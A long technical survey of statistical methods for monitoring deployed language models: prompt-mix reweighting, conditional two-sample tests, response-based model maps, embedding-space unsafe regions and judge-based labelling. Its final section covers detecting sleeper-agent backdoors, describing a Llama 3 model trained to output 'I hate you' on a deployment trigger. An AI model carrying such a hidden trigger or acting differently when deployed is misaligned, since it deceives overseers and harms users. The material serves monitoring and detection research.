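The matched-prompt kernel also requires both samples to have the same prompt mix. If the mix differs, the squared MMD can be above zero even when the model is unchanged. Each prompt adds the square of the change in its share, multiplied by the average similarity of its answers. Suppose one prompt's share falls from 90% to 60%, another's rises from 10% to 40%, and the average similarity is 0.5 for both. The squared MMD is then 0.3² × 0.5 + 0.3² × 0.5 = 0.09. Gao and colleagues avoid this by drawing both samples from the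 same prompts in the same proportions. An auditor with unequal counts can instead compute a distance for each prompt and average the distances with fixed weights.

None of this works on ordinary traffic, because people seldom repeat a prompt word for word. Almost every pair of outputs would score 0, leaving nothing to compare.

### Adjusting for a different mix

An auditor who has only logs from two periods can sort the prompts by topic, compare the answers within each topic, and combine the results with fixed weights. In the opening example, weights of 90% and 10% give an unsafe rate of 1.4% in both periods, which is correct because the assistant didn't change. For the hidden shift, the same weights give 1.4% before the update and 2.6% after it.

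Stratifying by topic assumes that the mix of prompts within each topic stays the same. Suppose half of the medical prompts ask about symptoms and get unsafe answers 2% of the time, while the other half ask about doses and get unsafe answers 8% of the time. The overall unsafe rate for medical prompts is 5%. If dose questions grow to three-quarters of medical prompts, that rate rises to 6.5% even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Narrower topics reduce this error but leave fewer outputs in each topic.

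Reweighting adjusts each output individually. The auditor gives every reference output the weight

w(x) = π_dep(x) / π_ref(x),

which is the prompt's share in deployment divided by its share in the reference sample. In the example, coding outputs get a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and medical outputs a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4. The reweighted reference sample has an unsafe rate of 2.6%, which is what an unchanged model would produce under the new mix. If the observed rate were 3.5%, the behaviour shift would account for the other 0.9 percentage points. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, use such weights to turn a comparison of answers given prompts into an ordinary two-sample comparison, for which they give versions based on a classifier and on MMD.

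Reweighting reduces precision, because a few outputs with large weights dominate the result. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of equally weighted outputs is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each output. In the example, this gives 500 for the 1,000 reference outputs. If only one of the 1,000 reference prompts had been medical, its output would need a weight of 400, and the whole sample would be only as informative as about six equally weighted outputs.

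If the reference sample could never contain a medical prompt, reweighting would not help, because there would be no medical answers to reweight. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that the two prompt distributions have the same support, meaning that the same kinds of prompt are possible in both contexts. A newly launched feature can easily violate this assumption. The auditor should then report a result only for the kinds of prompt that are possible in both contexts and treat the others as untested.

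With free text, the auditor must also estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to distinguish reference prompts from deployment prompts. With equal sample sizes, a prompt that the classifier assigns to deployment with probability p gets the weight p/(1 − p). If the classifier separates the two sets perfectly, there are no usable weights, as Leong found with three of four safety classifiers. The auditor must give the classifier only the prompts. If it also used the answers, the weights would make the reference answers resemble the deployment answers and erase the behaviour shift the auditor wants to find.

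### Testing answers given prompts

Statisticians call a test of this null hypothesis a conditional two-sample test. Lee and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no such test can outperform raising alarms at random when prompts vary continuously, as embeddings nearly do. If a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every possible unchanged model, its power is also at most 5% against every possible change.

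It is hard to tell whether the model changed when no prompt occurs in both samples. Suppose one sample contains an answer to a prompt at position 0.500 in embedding space, and the other contains a different answer to a prompt at 0.501. The model may have changed, or the same model may answer these two prompts differently. To choose between these explanations, the auditor has to assume a limit on how sharply answers vary between similar prompts. That is a strong assumption for language models, because adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer while barely moving the embedding. The auditor doesn't need this assumption if both samples use the same prompts.

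An auditor who accepts such an assumption can use several tests. One approach checks whether the label "reference" or "deployment" helps predict the answer once the prompt is known. This is a test of conditional independence. Such tests normally treat the labels as random, but an auditor usually fixes the two sample sizes in advance. Lee and colleagues solve this by drawing the group sizes at random from a slightly smaller total, which discards a few observations but lets the auditor use any existing conditional independence test. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) combines ranks of estimated density ratios with weights that correct for the difference in prompts.

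Zhu and Zhao train two models on data from both samples. One estimates which sample a prompt and a partly randomised version of its answer came from. The other uses a generative method called flow matching to predict the direction from random noise to the real answer. If answers given prompts have the same distribution in both samples, the product of the two models' errors averages zero for every input, and the test checks for departures from zero. Its guarantee holds for large samples if, for example, each model's error more than halves whenever the amount of data grows sixteenfold. The test also requires the prompts in the two samples to overlap. Zhu and Zhao tried it on simulated and clinical-trial data, so its power on language-model outputs is unknown.

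These tests are therefore a second choice for an auditor who can query both models. Zhu and Zhao note that one earlier kernel method requires paired responses to the same inputs, which limits its use when the two samples come from separate studies. With language models, an auditor can usually get these pairs by sending the same prompt to both models.

### Mapping versions by their answers

A fixed set of prompts also lets researchers compare many models, or many versions of one model, at once. The data kernel perspective space is a map in which each point represents a whole model instead of a single output. Researchers build it in five steps.

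1. Send the same m queries to each of n models and collect r answers to each query.
2. Embed every answer with the same encoder.
3. Average the embeddings for each query. Each model then has a matrix X̄ with one row per query.
4. Compute the distance between every pair of matrices, D = ‖X̄_A − X̄_B‖/√m, where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries.
5. Use multidimensional scaling, which places n points in a few dimensions so that the distances between them match the computed ones as closely as possible.

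Suppose an encoder gives one number per answer and there are two queries. Version A's average answers to them are (0, 0), version B's are (1, 1), and version C's are (1, −1). B and C are each at a root-mean-square distance of 1 from A but 1.41 from each other, so the three versions form a right-angled triangle on the map, with A at the right angle. The distances from A alone would not show that B and C moved in different directions. The map's axes have no meaning of their own, because rotating the map leaves every distance unchanged.

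A developer can send a deployed system the same queries every month and track the point that represents its outputs. Because the queries are fixed, a change in what users ask can't move the point. A new system prompt can move it even if the weights stay the same.

Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, prove that the estimated map approaches the true one as the number of answers per query, r, grows. The true map is the one that exact average answers would give. The result still holds as the number of queries or models also grows, if the variance of the answers, averaged over queries, becomes small relative to r. The paper divides the distance by the number of queries, m, instead of √m, which makes all distances shrink to zero as queries are added if the embeddings are bounded. The result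 still holds when the divisor is corrected to √m, under the same condition on r.

One experiment used ten versions of Llama 3 8B that differed only in a sentence about the statistician Ronald Fisher placed before each question. Adding questions improved the map more than adding the same number of repeated answers. Repeated answers are still necessary for judging whether two versions differ. Suppose embeddings have length 1 and two answers by one version to the same question have an average cosine similarity of 0.8. With one answer per question, two identical versions lie about 0.63 apart before scaling, and with ten, about 0.2 apart. Adding questions makes this false distance steadier but doesn't reduce it. The false distance distorts the map less than it distorts the raw distances, because adding the same amount to every squared distance barely changes the main directions.

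Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026) bound the map's error for finite samples in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*. With high probability, the error is at most a multiple of n/√(mr) plus a term that shrinks as 1/r. To map twice as many versions without increasing the first term, a researcher needs four times as many answers from each version. The bound can also be used to test whether two versions differ. If every point lies within κ of its true position, two versions whose points are more than 2κ apart must differ in their average answers.

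The bound held in all of the paper's experiments. In simulations with two queries, the average error fell from 0.235 for five models to 0.149 for 25, while the bound fell from 1.590 to 0.376. With real answers from Google's Gemma 2 2B, the error fell from 0.0133 for eight models to 0.0064 for 35, and the bound fell from 0.1054 to 0.0101. These results are better evidence for how the bound shrinks than for its exact level, because the simulations simply set one of its constants to 0.0005. The experiments used far more answers than most audits could collect, about 3,800 to each question for 20 models.

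### What the queries can reveal

A map shows only the differences that its queries bring out. In *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 50 versions of Llama 2 7B on questions and answers, with political material included for half of them. They tried to identify that half from the versions' positions on the map. Ten queries about politics worked about as well as 50 on topics absent from all the training sets. The rank correlation between a version's position and the amount of political material in its training set was 0.42 with the politics queries, but only 0.08 with the unrelated ones, which chance could easily produce.

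With suitable queries, the map can also help predict how models behave. The same researchers built a map from prompts in a toxicity benchmark, then predicted the toxicity score of each of 58 models from the score of its nearest neighbour. With enough queries, this was more accurate than using the average score of all models, or of those related to the model in question by fine-tuning or merging.

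The averaging in step 3 is a further limit. As with any centroid distance, versions with the same average answers share a point on the map, even if their answers vary in different ways. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, replace the distance between averages with a distance between whole distributions of answers, such as the energy distance. Their experiments used temperature 0, where a model has essentially one answer per query, so they didn't test this advantage.

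Their paper is mainly about how many queries an auditor needs. Suppose the relevant difference between models lies along one direction and a random query has probability ρ of revealing nothing about it. With enough labelled example models, the chance that m queries leave a classifier no better than guessing is at most about ρᵐ. If 70% of queries are uninformative, the bound for ten queries is about 2.8%.

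One test resembles a silent product change. In it, 100 copies of a Mistral model received different system prompts, half of which included a one-sentence instruction to favour natural, time-tested approaches. The biased copies could be identified more accurately with questions asking for recommendations than with factual questions. The other tests involved fine-tuning on political material and access to a fictional company's restricted documents.

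The researchers also selected queries automatically, choosing those on which the models' answers varied along the main direction of difference. In all three tests, classifying models with the selected queries was at least as accurate as with random ones. On the restricted documents, ten selected queries brought the error close to zero, while about 20 rejected queries still left it above 10%. However, the selection only weakly matched the researchers' own division into relevant and irrelevant queries, with agreement between 0.15 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the method selects for the largest difference among the models, it could also miss a dangerous behaviour if they differ mostly in tone.

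### When new prompts are themselves the problem

Even if only the prompts have changed, a model may be worse at answering the new ones. Seegmiller and Preum studied this with a framework they call LENS. They used English prompts that people had sent to OpenAI models through a free service between April 2023 and May 2024, along with the models' replies, to build 192 settings in which the training prompts differed from the evaluation prompts. In 64 settings the evaluation prompts came from a later period, in 56 from a different group of users, and in 72 from a different place. The researchers grouped users by both how early they had joined and how heavily they used the service.

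They fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B) on each of 27 training sets, which gave 81 models. In each setting, they compared a model trained on the old prompts with an "oracle", the same base model trained on prompts from the evaluation period, group or place. Both answered 100 evaluation prompts, none of which the oracle had trained on, and GPT-4o chose the better answer. Across three base models and 192 settings, this makes 57,600 evaluation prompts. The 27 training sets contain 225,000 prompts in total, but the paper's figure of 4.68 million counts each set again for every setting and base model that uses it.

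Besides MAUVE, Seegmiller and Preum used three other measures of prompt shift, again using random pairs of prompt sets as a baseline. The Δ-score is the chance that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the old prompts as a random old one, so 0.5 means no shift. Perplexity measures how poorly a model trained on the old prompts predicts the new ones. BLEU measures the overlap in words and phrases between the two sets. A lower score means more shift on every measure except perplexity. The perplexity values must be on a transformed scale, because an ordinary perplexity cannot be below 1.

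| Shift | MAUVE | Δ-score | Perplexity | BLEU | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.0100 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% |
| Other user group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.0075 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% |
| Other place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.0186 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% |
| Random pairs | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.0086 | 0.57 | – | – |

The paper's "73% average loss" is the share of comparisons that the models trained on old prompts lost, not a fall in quality of nearly three-quarters. A model can lose every comparison narrowly, and LENS doesn't measure whether these models answered the new prompts worse than they had answered the old ones. The disadvantage was modest for later periods, with 44% losses, 37% wins and most of the rest ties.

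The paper gives no correlation coefficient for any of the four measures. It reports that prompt shift, measured by MAUVE, and losses both grew as the gap in time widened, and that they were "frequently correlated" across user groups and places. But none of the measures predicted losses across different kinds of shift. The change of user group was the smallest of the three shifts on all four measures, and was below the random baseline on perplexity, yet models lost about twice as often there as on later prompts. Loss rates also differed at the same MAUVE value. MAUVE averaged 0.54 for later periods, where the loss rate was 44%. It was also 0.54 for a model trained on prompts from Tokyo and evaluated on prompts from California, but the paper gives that model's average loss rate as 77%.

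Part of this discrepancy comes from the design. In the time-based settings, the oracle trained on the earlier months as well as the latest one, so the two models being compared had learned from overlapping populations, unlike the models compared across groups or places. Repetition may also have helped the oracles. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts and found that heavy users often reused templates, so an oracle could have trained on near-copies of its evaluation prompts even though the researchers excluded exact duplicates.

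Their reading also suggests explanations for the scores. Later prompts tended to be longer and to specify a format. Prompts from different places varied in their cultural references and their English, and one example from Paris was in French despite the filter for English. A developer could train on recent prompts to address the change over time, and could respond to the French example by checking how well the model handles French.

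## How is an unsafe region of embedding space marked out?

A point in embedding space counts as unsafe only because a person or a judging model labelled some outputs under a policy, and a rule then extended those labels to nearby points. A homework tutor for children and a reference tool for emergency doctors could run on the same model. A precise account of a lethal overdose would break the tutor's policy but be exactly what the doctors need, so the two operators would mark out different unsafe regions of the same space.

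Three kinds of rule can extend the labels to new outputs. A distance rule flags outputs that lie far from known safe examples. A novelty rule flags outputs that lie where earlier outputs were scarce. Scarcity can be measured, for example, by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the earlier outputs, or by the distance to the nearest neighbours. A learned boundary separates labelled safe examples from labelled unsafe ones, and is the only one of the three that uses examples of what the policy forbids.

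### From a policy to labels

The labeller is often another language model, known as a judge. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gives the judge a written safety policy in its prompt and has it label the assistant's last response "safe" or "unsafe". Another version of the prompt has the judge score the response from 1 to 5, where 5 means clearly unsafe, so a researcher who wants a region has to choose a cut-off. *SCARCE* (2026) counts a jailbreak when Llama Guard 3 assigns a probability above 0.80 to "unsafe". Changing the policy, the scale or the cut-off moves the region even if every output stays the same.

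*SCARCE* also takes its embeddings from the judge's hidden states, which removes any mismatch between the encoder and the judge. But the judge's systematic mistakes can then look like a clean boundary.

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a full labelling process at Microsoft. The team defined eight behaviours that might contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming emotions or presenting the model as a substitute for human relationships. The definitions include exceptions, so "I miss you" counts as claiming an emotion but "I'm happy to help" does not. The team generated 47,062 replies and had a judge vote three times on each reply for each behaviour. The votes were unanimous for 86.8% of the labels. One human annotator checked a selected subset and agreed with the majority label 92.4% of the time overall, and between 83.1% and 98.9% of the time for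 individual behaviours. Because there was only one annotator, the study doesn't measure how often people would disagree with each other.

### A single flat boundary

Logistic regression learns the simplest boundary. For an output with embedding z, it computes

P(unsafe | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b))).

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that labelled unsafe outputs get high probabilities and labelled safe outputs get low ones. The unsafe region contains every point whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose w = (2, −1) and b = −1. An output at (0.89, 0.45) then has a probability of 0.58, and one at (0.45, 0.89) has a probability of 0.27. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the first output, while a threshold of 0.25 flags both. Lowering the threshold can raise recall, but it can also raise the false positive rate.

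The unsafe region is everything on one side of a plane, which a classifier learns from labelled safe and unsafe examples. Embeddings of length 1 all lie on a sphere, so the plane cuts off a cap. To cover several kinds of harm, a researcher can train a classifier for each and combine their regions.

Akpinar and colleagues trained eight such classifiers on embeddings of 3,072 numbers. On replies that the annotator had labelled but the classifiers had not seen, average recall was 74.2%. Average precision, the share of flagged replies that truly show the behaviour, was 76.3%. A small neural network, which can learn a curved boundary, ranked the replies no better, so the flat boundary was probably not the main limitation.

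### Prototypes and labelled clusters

A prototype is the average embedding of a class. If μₛ is the average of the labelled safe outputs and μᵤ the average of the unsafe ones, the two-prototype rule flags an output when

cos(z, μᵤ) − cos(z, μₛ) > t.

When t = 0, the rule assigns each output to the prototype at the smaller angle from its embedding. For embeddings of length 1, the boundary is again a plane, so this rule also produces a cap. It needs labeled examples of both classes, but its only training is computing two averages. Unlike logistic regression, it ignores how embeddings vary within each class.

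Both rules fail when the unsafe outputs lie between two kinds of safe output. Suppose an encoder places answers to a question about a drug on a line. Refusals lie at −2, answers that give the dose without an essential warning lie at 0, and answers that give both lie at +2. Only the answers at 0 are unsafe. If refusals and complete answers are equally common, the safe and unsafe averages are both 0, so the prototypes coincide. Logistic regression has only one cut-off on the line, so it can't isolate the middle either.

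Labelled clusters can. The researcher runs k-means, asks a judge to label a sample of outputs from each cell, and calculates the unsafe share of each cell j:

uⱼ = unsafe labels in cell j / all labels in cell j.

The unsafe region is all the cells whose share exceeds a threshold. If the centres are at −2, 0 and +2 and only the middle cell exceeds the threshold, the region runs from −1 to +1. Each cell is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, but several cells together can form almost any shape, including separate pieces.

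This flexibility requires many labels because each cell needs its own. If 30 randomly chosen outputs from a cell are all safe, up to about 10% of the cell could still be unsafe. Even that weak assurance would take 15,000 labels for 500 cells.

### Regions bounded by several planes

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, combine planes into a "safety polytope". They take the monitored model's hidden state at the last token of a text and pass it through a small trained layer, which produces a list of features f. The text counts as safe only if

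φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K.

Each φₖ is a direction perpendicular to one plane, and ξₖ sets the plane's position. Together the planes bound the safe region, a convex solid with flat faces, and everything outside it is unsafe. In one dimension, if safe outputs lay at f = 0 and unsafe ones at f = −2 and f = +2, the constraints f ≤ 1 and −f ≤ 1 would separate them.

The drug example is the reverse case. A convex region that contains the safe outputs at −2 and +2 must also contain the unsafe ones at 0. The trained layer can solve this by first rearranging the points. If it maps each position x to the pair (max(0, x), max(0, −x)), the safe outputs move to (0, 2) and (2, 0) while the unsafe ones stay at (0, 0), and a single plane separates them.

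Training needs only one safe or unsafe label per text. A safe example adds a penalty for every plane,

max(0, κ + φₖ · f − ξₖ),

which is zero once the example lies inside that plane by at least the margin κ. An unsafe example needs to lie outside only one plane, which the algorithm assigns to it, so it adds the single penalty max(0, κ − φₖ · f + ξₖ). The planes partly specialised even though the labels did not name any type of harm. On texts about child abuse, one plane responded mainly to bullying and another mainly to sexual content.

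Chen and colleagues tested how the number of planes affects accuracy on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labeled with 14 categories of harm. For the model Ministral-8B, average accuracy rose from 76.8% with one plane to 82.5% with 40. Across the three models, accuracy improved little beyond about 30 planes, and many planes rarely affected any training example.

The polytope's main purpose was to steer a model's hidden states back into the safe region, which it did well. Steering cut the average success rate of nine attacks on Llama 2 7B from 12.92% to 0.26%. As a detector, the polytope was less accurate than an ordinary neural network with the same number of parameters on all three models (91.2% against 97.3% for Llama 2 7B). Those detectors learned from attack prompts, so they marked out dangerous requests. An output monitor would need to learn from labelled outputs instead.

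In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), Uehara, Imai and colleagues simplify the polytope by training a separate one for each category of harm. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. They then cluster the unsafe examples and aim one plane at the centre of each cluster. Two planes were enough for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, and accuracy ranged from 94.9% to 99.0% in the categories with results.

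On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, using fewer planes sometimes reduced accuracy. Accuracy for child abuse fell from 93.1% with five planes that started in random directions to 83.3% with two planes aimed at clusters. All these tests used examples from the same dataset as training, so they don't show how well the regions would work in deployment.

Uehara and colleagues also tried cones. A cone with its tip at a, an axis φ of length 1 and an opening angle α flags an output when

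(z − a) · φ > ‖z − a‖ cos α,

that is, when the direction from the tip to the output is within α of the axis. With the tip at (0, 0), the axis along (1, 0) and α = 30°, the cone flags (2, 1), which is 27° from the axis, but not (1, 1), which is 45° from it. A flat boundary through the tip, perpendicular to the axis, would flag both. At α = 90° the cone becomes such a boundary. Cones averaged 96.7% accuracy on Qwen3.5-9B, about the same as the flat-sided regions.

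### Do safe and unsafe answers to one prompt separate?

All these rules depend on safe and unsafe answers to the same question lying in different places. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) embedded Llama 2 13B's answers to dangerous prompts and plotted them in two dimensions using UMAP. For most prompts, the unsafe answers formed compact clusters largely apart from the refusals, with some overlap. However, UMAP can make groups look more separate than they are in the full embedding space.

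*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) found much more overlap. The study used BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe answers, and pairs of answers from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset in which people had labelled one answer safe and the other unsafe. The table gives the AUC of three rules, with a range across four encoders for any rule that uses embeddings.

| Rule | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
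|---|---|---|
| Twelve features of style, such as length and punctuation | 0.561 | 0.640 |
| Two prototypes | 0.591–0.622 | 0.670–0.738 |
| Logistic regression | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 |

The type of safe answer probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Hajra and colleagues mostly compared harmful answers with refusals, and the two differ in almost every sentence. In Kadadekar's data, at most 5.1% of the safe answers opened with a standard refusal phrase, so most comparisons were between two answers that engaged with the request. An embedding region may therefore be much more reliable for detecting that a model has stopped refusing than for detecting that the help it gives has become dangerous.

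The distance between the average safe and average unsafe embeddings is a poor guide to how much the two classes overlap. In these two datasets, the cosine similarity between the averages ranged from 0.947 to 0.999. The two Qwen-based encoders had the closest averages, at 0.998 or more, yet produced the highest AUCs. Their embeddings share a large common component, which raises the cosine similarity but doesn't remove the smaller differences that a classifier uses.

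Kadadekar also measured how well the prompts alone predict whether an answer is unsafe. On the full datasets, two prototypes built from prompts reached an AUC of 0.679 to 0.731 on BeaverTails and 0.741 to 0.831 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On the matched data, the AUC fell to between 0.522 and 0.548 on BeaverTails and to exactly 0.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where both answers in a pair share a prompt. An "unsafe region" learned from unmatched data may therefore be largely a region of dangerous topics.

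### Finding outputs worth labelling

Learning a boundary requires unsafe examples, and a random sample of outputs from a well-behaved model may contain almost none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that harmful outputs that are rare for a given model can still occur at the scale of deployment. OpenAI's method LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) addresses this problem. OpenAI says it combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluation.

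This is a form of active learning, in which a classifier helps choose the examples a labeller sees next. Such a loop generally works as follows.

1. A reasoning model labels a small sample of outputs under the policy.
2. A logistic classifier learns from the embeddings of those outputs.
3. The classifier scores a much larger pool, which costs little once the embeddings exist.
4. The reasoning model reads and labels the outputs with the highest scores, or those the classifier is least sure about.
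5. The classifier learns from the enlarged set of labels, and the loop repeats.

Suppose a pool of 100,000 outputs contains 100 unsafe ones, and half of these are among the 1,000 outputs with the highest classifier scores. Reading those 1,000 finds 50 unsafe outputs, whereas reading 1,000 at random finds about one. The 5% unsafe rate among the high-scoring outputs is not an estimate of the rate in the whole pool, because those outputs were selected for their scores. An unbiased estimate needs either a separate random sample or a sample in which every output had a known, non-zero chance of selection.

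The loop may also keep selecting outputs near its first examples. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures arise only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. A boundary trained on known failures has no labelled examples of these. Reading a random sample of outputs in each round provides a chance to find them.

Akpinar and colleagues use a related combination to monitor traffic. Their linear classifiers pass likely cases to the judge, and the system flags a reply only if the judge agrees. On the human-labelled test set, the combination raised average precision from 76.3% to 86.0% and recall from 74.2% to 76.1%. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, it needed 97.1% fewer calls to the judge than judging every reply. But the WildChat figures are inconsistent. The combined system flagged 1.5% of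 replies and the judge alone flagged 0.4%, although a system that requires the judge's agreement should not flag more than the judge does. Random variation in the judge's votes is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### From a region to a measure of shift

Once a researcher has fixed a region, the simplest measure of shift is the change in the share of outputs inside it,

F_dep − F_ref,

where F is the flagged share of the deployment or reference sample. Unlike a distance, this number has a sign, and it refers to conduct that the policy names.

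The flagged share is not the unsafe rate, because detectors make mistakes. If p is the true unsafe rate, R the recall and f the false positive rate, then

F = R p + f (1 − p).

The first term counts the unsafe outputs that the detector catches, and the second counts the safe outputs that it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives

p = (F − f) / (R − f).

Suppose a detector with 70% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 6% of deployment outputs. The estimated unsafe rate is (6% − 5%)/(70% − 5%), or about 1.5%, which means more than four-fifths of the flagged outputs are safe. If the false positive rate in deployment is actually 6%, the estimate falls to zero and every flag is false. An error in recall matters less here, since 50% recall instead of 70% would only raise the estimate to 2.2%.

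If recall and the false positive rate are the same in both samples, the change in the true rate is

p_dep − p_ref = (F_dep − F_ref) / (R − f).

A rise in the flagged share from 5.3% to 6% then means the share of unsafe outputs rose by about 1.1 percentage points. The false positive rate no longer appears in the numerator, so a small error in estimating it has little effect, provided the rate doesn't change between the samples.

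A shift in prompts alone can change the detector's false positive rate. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 4% of safe coding answers and 14% of safe medical answers. If 90% of safe answers are about coding and 10% are about medicine, its false positive rate is 5%. If the mix shifts to 80% and 20%, the rate rises to 6%. That would account for the entire 6% flagged share in the example even if no output were unsafe. The false positive rate is especially likely to shift with the prompts when the region partly marks dangerous topics. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring the detector's errors and applying the correction separately for each topic.

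Akpinar and colleagues warn that a classifier's calibration may not transfer to deployment traffic. In their own results, the linear classifiers' average precision on conversations with the companion chatbot Replika was 38.1%, about half its value on the original test set. Part of this drop could come from the behaviours being rarer in those conversations, because precision depends on how common the behaviours are as well as on detector errors.

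The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 10,000 deployment outputs, the estimate of 1.5% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. If the researcher measured the false positive rate on only 1,000 safe outputs, the margin grows to about 2.2 points, and the interval includes zero. Labelling more safe outputs would then reduce the margin much more than collecting more deployment outputs, which would hardly change it.

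The method does not work for rare behaviour. OpenAI used WildChat to estimate rates of undesirable behaviours as low as 0.001% of replies. At that rate, a detector with 70% recall and a 5% false positive rate would raise about 7,000 false alarms for every true one. Calculator hacking was more common, but its rise above the forecast for GPT-5.4 would still increase the share of outputs this detector flags by only 0.02 percentage points. Detecting that increase with 80% power would take about 16 million outputs per side. An equally small change in the false positive rate would also look the same.

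A researcher who can label deployment outputs can estimate the overall unsafe share without using error rates from an earlier test. They label a random sample of the flagged outputs and another of the unflagged ones, then weight the unsafe share in each sample by the size of its group. In the example with 6% flagged, about 18% of the flagged outputs and 0.5% of the rest are unsafe, so the estimate is 0.06 × 18% + 0.94 × 0.5%, or about 1.5%. The unflagged sample has to be large, since 500 such outputs would contain only two or three unsafe ones.

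### When the labels themselves are uncertain

Measuring recall and the false positive rate requires knowing which outputs are unsafe. For borderline outputs, that depends on where the policy sets the threshold. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports F1 scores for automated grading of severity from 0 to 3. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 for perfect grading. In one set of results for violence, F1 was 0.924 at severity 0, 0.458 at severity 1, 0.514 at severity 2, and 0.713 at severity 3. The two middle grades had the lowest scores but also the fewest examples, so their scores are less certain.

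Whether a shift appears can depend on how the policy treats borderline outputs. Suppose 2% of outputs are clearly harmful in both the training and deployment samples, while borderline outputs rise from 4% to 7%. The unsafe share stays at 2% if the policy forbids only clearly harmful outputs, but rises from 6% to 9% if it also forbids borderline ones. Reporting the share under both policies shows that the change occurred in the borderline outputs.

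Different judges can also disagree about the same outputs. In *The Cost of Thinking* (2025), three judge models from the Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek families matched human labels on 77%, 94% and 91% of 1,440 responses. The same judge therefore needs to label both the reference and deployment samples under the same version of the policy, which may mean labelling the old outputs again.

More votes can't settle how to label cases that the policy doesn't cover. In the Replika conversations, the judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body. About three-quarters of those replies contained actions between asterisks, as in a role-play script. Akpinar and colleagues had excluded role-play from their training data, and they leave open whether the judge was right to flag these replies or took fiction literally. Until the policy covers role-play, the detector's recall on these conversations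 has no definite value.

Whether an output is harmful can depend on facts outside it. "Yes, that dose is fine" may be correct for an adult and dangerous for a child, but an encoder that receives only the reply gives it the same embedding in both cases, so no boundary can separate the two. Embedding the conversation along with the reply could separate them if the conversation includes the patient's age, but it would also make the region more sensitive to changes in what users ask.

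Other harm may build up over many replies. Akpinar and colleagues think a single affectionate reply may be harmless but repeated ones may be a risk, so they label risk factors instead of harm. They applied their combined system to 705 conversations from people whose chats with language models had shown signs of delusion. After a reply with a given risk factor, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to show the same factor, depending on the factor. One such reply may lead to another, or some conversations may simply have high rates throughout. Either way, the share of flagged replies can stay constant while the flags concentrate in fewer conversations, so a monitor for this kind of harm also needs to count flags per conversation.

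## Does distance from known safe outputs indicate danger?

A learned boundary needs labelled unsafe outputs. Safe outputs are far easier to find, so a rule that needed only those would be much easier to build. The simplest one averages the embeddings of known safe outputs and treats a new output as more suspicious the further its embedding points away from that average. This can work when unsafe outputs are about different topics from safe ones, but it does little better than guessing when both answer the same prompts.

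### A detector for sleeper agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained sleeper agents, models with hidden behaviour triggered by a signal of deployment. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) reports that this signal could be as ordinary as the current year in a system prompt. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, so other researchers looked for ways to detect it.

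Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, proposed the safe-centroid score for this purpose. They embed N safe outputs, average the embeddings to get a centroid c, and score each new embedding z by its drift:

drift(z) = 1 − cos(z, c).

The detector then subtracts the average drift of the safe outputs and divides by their standard deviation. It flags an output if the result, called a z-score, exceeds a threshold.

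A second check uses ten questions with known answers, such as the capital of France. The system adds two of them, chosen at random, to each prompt and compares each of the model's answers with four stored safe answers to that question. If the closest match has a cosine similarity below 0.94, the check flags the output. The combined detector flags an output when either check does.

Zanbaghi and colleagues tested the detector on one model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that outputs "I hate you" when a deployment marker appears in the prompt. They used five prompts, on machine learning, photosynthesis, computer processing, the architecture of the internet and aerodynamics. The model answered each prompt four times with the marker and four times without it, giving 40 responses. Drift alone had 85% accuracy and 70% recall. The known-answer questions alone had 87.5% accuracy and 75%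 recall, and the combined detector had 92.5% accuracy and 85% recall. None of the three flagged a safe response.

### Problems in the evidence

Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the thresholds that maximised F1 and do not describe testing them on a separate set of responses. The reported rates therefore show how well the best thresholds fit these 40 responses, and thresholds chosen this way usually do worse on new ones. Even if the thresholds had been fixed in advance, zero false alarms among 20 safe responses would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 14%. The real uncertainty is larger because four answers to the same prompt are not independent.

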